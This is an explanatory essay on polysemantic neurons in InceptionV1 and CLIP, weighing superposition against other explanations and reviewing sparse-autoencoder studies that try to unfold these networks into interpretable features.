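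Superposition and misalignment both assume that features are directions. There is some evidence from InceptionV1 against a strict version of that assumption. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, researchers at the company Conjecture multiplied one layer's activations by a constant, which keeps their direction the same, and found that what later layers detected changed in meaning.

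### Concepts that people have no word for

Whether a neuron's facets seem unrelated also depends on who is judging. A comment under the Alignment Forum post describes a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction becomes more active when the system warms up, and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic, but a physicist would recognise a single quantity. Nothing in a network's training makes it divide the world the way people's words do.

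The Circuits researchers ran into this problem with the tilted-circle detector 4a:406 and with "Imbewu" in the image for a South Africa neuron. Some CLIP neurons they judged polysemantic or uninterpretable may be similar.

The weakness of this explanation is that anyone can invent a concept to cover any list of things. An invented concept is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something new. Entropy does, because a physicist who suspected that the direction tracks entropy would expect, before testing it, that it responds to melting ice. A concept behind 4e:55 would have to cover all of the neuron's known facets and also let researchers predict another kind of picture that excites it.

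*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a criterion that depends less on vocabulary. A neuron is clearly polysemantic if it combines features that are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. A neuron that combines heat with the mixing of gases doesn't meet this criterion, because both raise entropy through the same physics. Cats and cars have no comparable link, but they do appear on the same streets. Nearly everything in photographs is connected in some such way, so someone has to decide how weak a connection must be to be ignored.

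Later layers have to separate cats from cars again, which also counts against the idea that the neuron represents a hidden concept. The neuron could still represent one as a step towards something else.

### Telling the explanations apart

Training InceptionV1 with wider layers would test whether scarcity causes the mixtures, and could also help separate the other explanations. If the mixtures come from accidents of the kind Lecomte and colleagues describe, doubling the number of neurons should only halve the number of mixed ones, even once the layer has a neuron for every feature. Widening the layer would do little about mixtures that arise because features don't line up with neurons, and a neuron for an unfamiliar concept should turn up at every width. But a wider network may learn features that the narrow one ignored, so the layer could fill up again and the mixtures persist.

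Training the network again from different random weights would be easier but less decisive. If the pairing were an accident, the new network should pair cats with something else, but superposition can also produce different pairings. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), toy networks that started from different random weights represented the same features but arranged them differently across their neurons. A pairing that recurred every time would be more informative, since neither accident nor superposition with arbitrary pairings would readily explain it. It would suggest a shared appearance, as in conjoined neurons, or a concept that people had missed.

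*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a remedy for accidental mixtures that could also serve as a test for them. A researcher would copy the mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same input, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and continue training. If the mixture was an accident, the copies may specialise, for example one in cats and the other in cars. But copying also adds a neuron to the layer, so the copies might specialise even if the mixture arose because the layer was short of neurons. The evidence for an accident would be stronger if many neurons split when copied and a wider layer trained from the start still contained mixtures.

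How well a later layer can recover the features also helps distinguish rotation from packing. In the two-neuron example without the ReLU, a weighted sum of the neurons recovers each feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues analyze a case of packing, in which one neuron stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare, but the best weighted sum never explains more than half of the variation in either, however rare they are. So a weighted sum of mixed4d's neurons could recover the car signal poorly even if the layer had kept it.

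A count of mixed4d's features would show whether the layer has more features than neurons, but Shi and colleagues point out that neuron labels don't establish how many features there are or the angles between them. Finding interpretable directions isn't enough either, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the methods for finding them can succeed without superposition. If someone found 528 mutually orthogonal directions that accounted for everything later layers use, and each direction had one meaning, misalignment between features and neurons would be a better explanation than superposition.

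A shortage of neurons should also affect some features more than others. In the model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, a shortage alone doesn't make features share. Depending on its importance, a feature may get a whole dimension or none at all. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing becomes worthwhile there only if the features' values have heavy enough tails, meaning that

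$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2} > 3$$

If a feature is 1 or −1 with equal chance on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, this ratio is $1/p$, so the condition holds when the feature is present less than a third of the time. Real image features aren't symmetric like this, but the prediction that rarer features share more could be tested in InceptionV1. The experiments on accidental mixtures used equally common features, so they give no such prediction.

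The car circuit counts most strongly against the idea that the network still can't tell the mixed things apart, because the car neuron 4c:447, one layer before the mixture, appears to respond only to cars. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the mixture is left over from early training, since all the layers learn at the same time and the mixture in mixed4d could have formed before the pure neuron in mixed4c. The circuit is also hard to reconcile with a single hidden concept that covers dogs and cars. The network would be building that concept by adding a finished car detector to evidence about dogs, which is what one would expect if dogs and cars were two separate cases.

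The circuit also doesn't match the accident that Lecomte and colleagues studied, at least in the version with a penalty. In that version, each feature ends up on a single neuron, while Olah and colleagues drew the car feature spread over three. Their drawing fits well with a looser kind of accident, in which random starting weights from the car neuron to several dog neurons survived training. It also fits a car direction that doesn't line up with any neuron of mixed4d, in a layer with room for every feature it holds. Without a count of the layer's features, we can't use the circuit to distinguish either of these from superposition.

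## What have later methods found inside InceptionV1 and CLIP?

The 2020 essay expressed the hope of "unfolding" a network into pure features but gave no method for doing so. The usual method today is the sparse autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Other researchers then applied the method to image models, including InceptionV1 and CLIP.

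### How a sparse autoencoder unfolds a layer

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a learned list, which researchers call a dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is direction $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which that direction is present. The autoencoder calculates each strength much as an ordinary neuron would, with weights $e_i$ and a constant $c_i$:

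$$f_i(x) = \max\big(0,\ \langle e_i,\ x-b\rangle + c_i\big)$$

With $\hat{x}$ for the rewritten vector, training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is small if the sum is close to the original vector. The second penalizes every direction in use, so the autoencoder represents each vector with only a few. The researcher chooses the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ and the number of directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

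In the earlier example with six features in four neurons, an autoencoder with six directions could describe the layer perfectly. It would replace the four neurons, which each respond to several features, with six units that each respond to one. The direction for feature {1,3}, which switches on neurons 1 and 3, would be (1, 0, 1, 0). Its strength would be $\max(0, n_1 + n_3 - 1)$, the same calculation that the reader neurons in the next layer performed.

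The method does not require researchers to know the features in advance, a requirement the group had criticized in research on disentangled representations. It also relies on only a few features being present at a time, the condition that makes superposition work.

### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1 for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a 2024 workshop paper. Gorton sampled activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. Training continued until each autoencoder had processed 5 billion vectors. The dictionaries had twice as many directions as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in the next two layers and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.

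To save computing, Gorton covered only one branch in each of the last two layers, the 3×3 branch in mixed3a and the 5×5 branch in mixed3b. The 5×5 branch has 96 neurons according to Szegedy and colleagues' table, which makes 768 directions at eight per neuron. A widely used copy of InceptionV1 normalised activations differently from the original, which changed its behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected this, so the results apply to the network that the Circuits researchers studied.

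Some of the directions explain neurons that the 2020 catalogue left unlabelled, such as conv2d1:44, which Gorton considered quite polysemantic. The autoencoder split it into detectors for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for striped patterns. Neuron 3b:376, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

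Gorton tested the directions with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between them, where no neuron peaks. The branch therefore already contained information about those orientations, spread over several neurons.

The paper also examined double curve neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split neuron 3b:359 mainly into three directions, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum strength of the double direction fell, and the maximum strengths of the two single directions grew.

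The autoencoder recovered the two curves separately from the same activation vectors, so other neurons in the branch must carry the information that 3b:359 loses. This is good evidence that curve features are spread over shared neurons, but it doesn't establish how many features the branch contains. The double direction never disappeared completely, and the autoencoder with the lowest penalty found three features.

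Gorton called the paper a very early report. It consists of examples that Gorton believed were typical but didn't argue were typical, and it gives no figure for how many of the directions are interpretable.

Gorton had studied single branches, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suits it best. Gorton then trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found that many features are spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so they happened to suit the single-branch method. The features Gorton had already found remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss others.

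### The layers that hold the cat and car neurons

The neurons that made superposition famous are deeper in the network, in mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed4e. Bozoukov's autoencoders for mixed4a to mixed4e covered all branches together, and each could use only 32 directions at a time. Bozoukov trained them on the ten strongest activation vectors from each photograph, about a billion in all, counting repeats. These layers have a 14×14 grid of positions, so this selection leaves out 186 of the 196 vectors in every image, including most of the weak responses in which a second facet might appear.

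In mixed4b and mixed4c, Bozoukov found that many directions concentrated in the 5×5 branch respond to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, such directions tend to respond to particular species. Directions for animal parts in mixed4d have roughly 40% to 60% of their weight on the 5×5 branch, which has only 64 of the layer's 528 neurons according to Szegedy and colleagues' table. So even these fairly specialised features use neurons from several branches.

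Bozoukov found a circuit that resembles the dog head circuit of 2020. Directions in mixed4b for animals facing left and for animals facing right both feed a direction in mixed4c for animal faces, which leads to directions in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and for dog legs. Bozoukov inferred these links somewhat indirectly, by removing the activation vector most related to a feature, finding the vector in the next layer that changed most, and picking the feature closest to it in direction.

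Bozoukov also describes a 2024 blog post in which Gorton moved on to mixed5b, the last module. Gorton reports interpretable features from polysemantic neurons there and a circuit running from mixed5a to mixed5b. In a preliminary test for the earlier paper, Gorton had found that most features in mixed5b are spread across branches, and only a small fraction are concentrated on the 5×5 branch.

Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov mentions 4e:55 or 4c:447, so their papers don't show whether the 2020 account of those two neurons was right. Bozoukov's autoencoders cover both mixed4d and mixed4e, so someone could examine 4e:55 by listing the directions in the mixed4e dictionary with the largest entries for neuron 55 and checking whether one responds only to cats and another only to cars.

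A test of the car circuit would use the weights from 4c:447 into mixed4d. With $w_k$ for the weight into neuron $k$, the connection to direction $i$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{528} w_k\, e_{ik}$$

where $e_i$ holds the weights that the autoencoder uses to read direction $i$. If the 2020 account is right, one direction that responds only to cars should have a large connection, and its entries should be large for 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417. Going by the channel counts, the first two neurons belong to the 3×3 branch and the third to the 5×5 branch. An autoencoder trained on a single branch would therefore have seen only part of the car feature.

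### Scoring neurons and directions in CLIP

The work on CLIP includes something that the two InceptionV1 papers lack, a numerical comparison between neurons and autoencoder directions. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored a unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. For every pair of images $n$ and $m$, a separate image model supplies a similarity $s_{nm}$. With $a_n$ for the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is a weighted average:

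$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a unit that rarely fires could then never reach the scores near 1 that the paper reports.

To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set held the 16 images that most activate one unit, and the 71 participants picked the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

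They then compared units in a version of CLIP that uses a transformer to process images. The table gives their results for its final output, a list of 768 numbers, with one of the two kinds of autoencoder they trained.

| Directions per neuron | Mean score | Best score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
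| 16 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

The directions clearly score better than the neurons, but the neurons' scores are suspicious. They are almost identical, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, and real neurons surely differ more than that in how focused they are.

The likely reason is that these units have no ReLU and so are never off. Suppose a neuron is at 1 for koalas, which make up 1% of the images, and at 0.5 for everything else. Pairs of koalas then carry only 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is about the average similarity of any two images, even though the neuron's top images are all koalas. If the neuron were at 0 for everything else, it would score very high. So the comparison partly measures whether a unit is usually off, which the autoencoder is designed to ensure.

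This also limits how far the result applies to the neurons that Goh and colleagues sampled in 2021. Those neurons come after a ReLU in a convolutional network, so their activations can be zero, and the researchers judged most of them interpretable.

The row with one direction per neuron is the most informative for superposition. Pach and colleagues found that about 90% of the autoencoder's directions scored higher than the neurons, even though it had no more directions than CLIP has neurons. Packing can't explain this gain, but we would expect it if features don't line up with neurons, as in the example of the rotated layer.

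Wider dictionaries explained more of the variation, from 67% to 78%, with about 20 directions active each time. This could mean the output holds more than 768 features, but a longer list of directions fits almost any data more closely. The perfect best score at 64 directions per neuron is also less impressive than it looks, since a direction that fires only for a few nearly identical photographs would also score perfectly.

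### Changing a feature and watching the result

A score based on images can't show whether CLIP uses a direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues tested this by changing the strengths of directions. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 directions on a late layer of another CLIP transformer. To test a direction, they used the autoencoder to convert an activation vector into direction strengths, changed the strength of that direction, and converted the result back. They then added whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that the new vector differed from the original only by the change they had made.

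Stevens and colleagues tested a classifier built on CLIP that recognized a photograph of a blue jay. They selected the bird's wing, and the autoencoder identified a direction that responds to blue feathers. When they reduced the direction's activation, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This change would be unlikely if the direction had been labeled wrongly.

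Other directions resemble the multifaceted neurons of 2021. One responds to the Rio de Janeiro skyline, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. So the question of whether a unit's facets belong together remains after unfolding. In DINOv2, a model trained without text, the closest match to the Brazil direction also fired for Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet were lamps.

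Stevens and colleagues picked these examples, and they didn't measure how often such edits work or compare them with edits to single neurons. Pach and colleagues measured the effect of their own edits across many directions, using LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, it wrote about pencils once they had raised a pencil direction far enough. They also asked it to name the picture in one word while raising one direction at a time. The average similarity between that word and the images that activate the direction most rose from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, correct names of ImageNet categories scored 0.28 and random ones 0.19.

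The comparison with neurons most relevant to the Circuits work is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers and 16 outsiders rated units from three image transformers, including CLIP, without knowing which were neurons and which were autoencoder directions. Both groups found the directions significantly more interpretable in every layer.

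They then looked for circuits of each kind. Starting from the network's score for a category, they worked backwards and picked the units with the strongest influence in each layer. To see how well a circuit explains the network, they set every other unit to its typical value and measured how much of the score remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

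Here $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(G)$ is the full network's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything replaced. Kim and colleagues averaged the results over circuits of different sizes. For CLIP, they got 32.4% with neurons, compared with 25.0% for randomly chosen neurons and 82.3% with directions. A small set of neurons therefore explains very little of what this CLIP model does, which supports the 2020 worry that polysemantic neurons would hinder the study of circuits.

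The neurons in this study are again coordinates with no ReLU applied to them individually, so InceptionV1's neurons might do better. The result also doesn't show whether the network packs in more features than it has neurons or its features are just not aligned with the neurons, because directions would make better circuits than neurons in either case.

Autoencoder directions don't always represent a single thing. In an early attempt on a CLIP transformer, posted on LessWrong, hugofry found that directions for dogs mixed breeds far more than other directions mixed categories. A direction for dogs in general needn't be polysemantic, but the autoencoder evidently separated the breeds poorly. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied the method to a convolutional network that classifies aircraft and found that some of the learned features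 were still polysemantic.

People also find some models' directions easier to understand than others'. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed participants what a direction responds to, then asked them to click where it would respond in a new image. On a scale where guessing gives 50, the median score was 79.7 for CLIP and 86 for a transformer of the same size trained on labelled categories. The analysis covered 377 participants and six models but included no neurons for comparison.

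Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the two-choice test that earlier studies used, including Borowski and colleagues' test of feature visualization. They replaced the images that strongly activate a unit with images from the middle of its range, which reveal almost nothing. Participants should have scored at chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer from the images that the unit doesn't respond to. So some of the success in such tests doesn't come from understanding the unit.

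### Do interpretable directions confirm superposition?

These findings don't prove that the 2020 researchers were right. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the method's assumptions: there are many more directions than neurons, the directions are almost orthogonal, and only a few are active at once. Researchers choose the number of directions and train for only a few to be active, so finding these two properties in the result is not evidence for them. Chiaburu and colleagues add that a dictionary can satisfy all three assumptions without its directions meaning anything to a person.

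Chiaburu and colleagues also adapted a test from language models. One model writes captions for the patches of an image, and a language model uses the captions and activations to guess what a direction responds to. A language model then uses that guess to predict the activations on other images, and the direction's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. They compared this test with six standard measures, including Pach and colleagues' score, on image models that included a close relative of CLIP. The measures correlated neither with one another nor with the new test. An autoencoder that scores well on one measure may therefore score poorly on another, so a claim that it is "more interpretable than neurons" should name the measure.

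Autoencoders also produce interpretable features from networks with random weights, probably because the structure is already in the data. Even a random network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors, so an autoencoder can group photographs of sky or grass even if the network was never trained. An interpretable direction is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature, and weaker evidence that it packed the feature in with others to save space. The evidence is stronger for the curve directions in InceptionV1, because researchers had already traced how the network detects curves. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reported a comparison with an untrained InceptionV1, which would be a simple control.

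Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. Chiaburu and colleagues cite five studies on how unstable or fragile the learned features are. If two autoencoders trained on the same layer return different lists, neither is an inventory of the layer's features, and neither list's length can show whether mixed4d holds more than 528 features. Features that appear in every run are more credible, though a feature could recur because it is common in the photographs.

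Some of this instability may have a harmless cause. Many properties of images vary continuously, and a list of separate directions has to cut them up somewhere. Suppose a network represents the orientation $\theta$ of a curve with two numbers, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that all curves lie on a circle in a plane. An autoencoder with $n$ evenly spaced directions that uses one at a time makes an error of at most

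$$\sin(\pi/n)$$

The error is 0.38 with 8 directions, 0.20 with 16 and 0.10 with 32. Each dictionary consists of sensible curve detectors, but there is no true number of features. Turning all the directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so two training runs could easily find different directions.

The curve features that Gorton found could be of this kind. They show that the network represents orientations for which it has no dedicated neuron, but dividing a continuous family more finely isn't the same as many unrelated features sharing a few neurons. Kim and colleagues found that curve detectors in a transformer together cover all angles, which is also consistent with a continuous family. Bozoukov found that the directions for animals in mixed4b and mixed4c form a ring when drawn in two dimensions with UMAP, and called it a manifold, meaning a continuous surface. UMAP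 tries to keep neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the ring is only weak evidence of a manifold.

Neuron 4e:55 would be a better test case than the curves, because cats and cars don't form a continuous family. If separate directions for cats and cars both used neuron 55, the split between them could not be an arbitrary division of a continuum.
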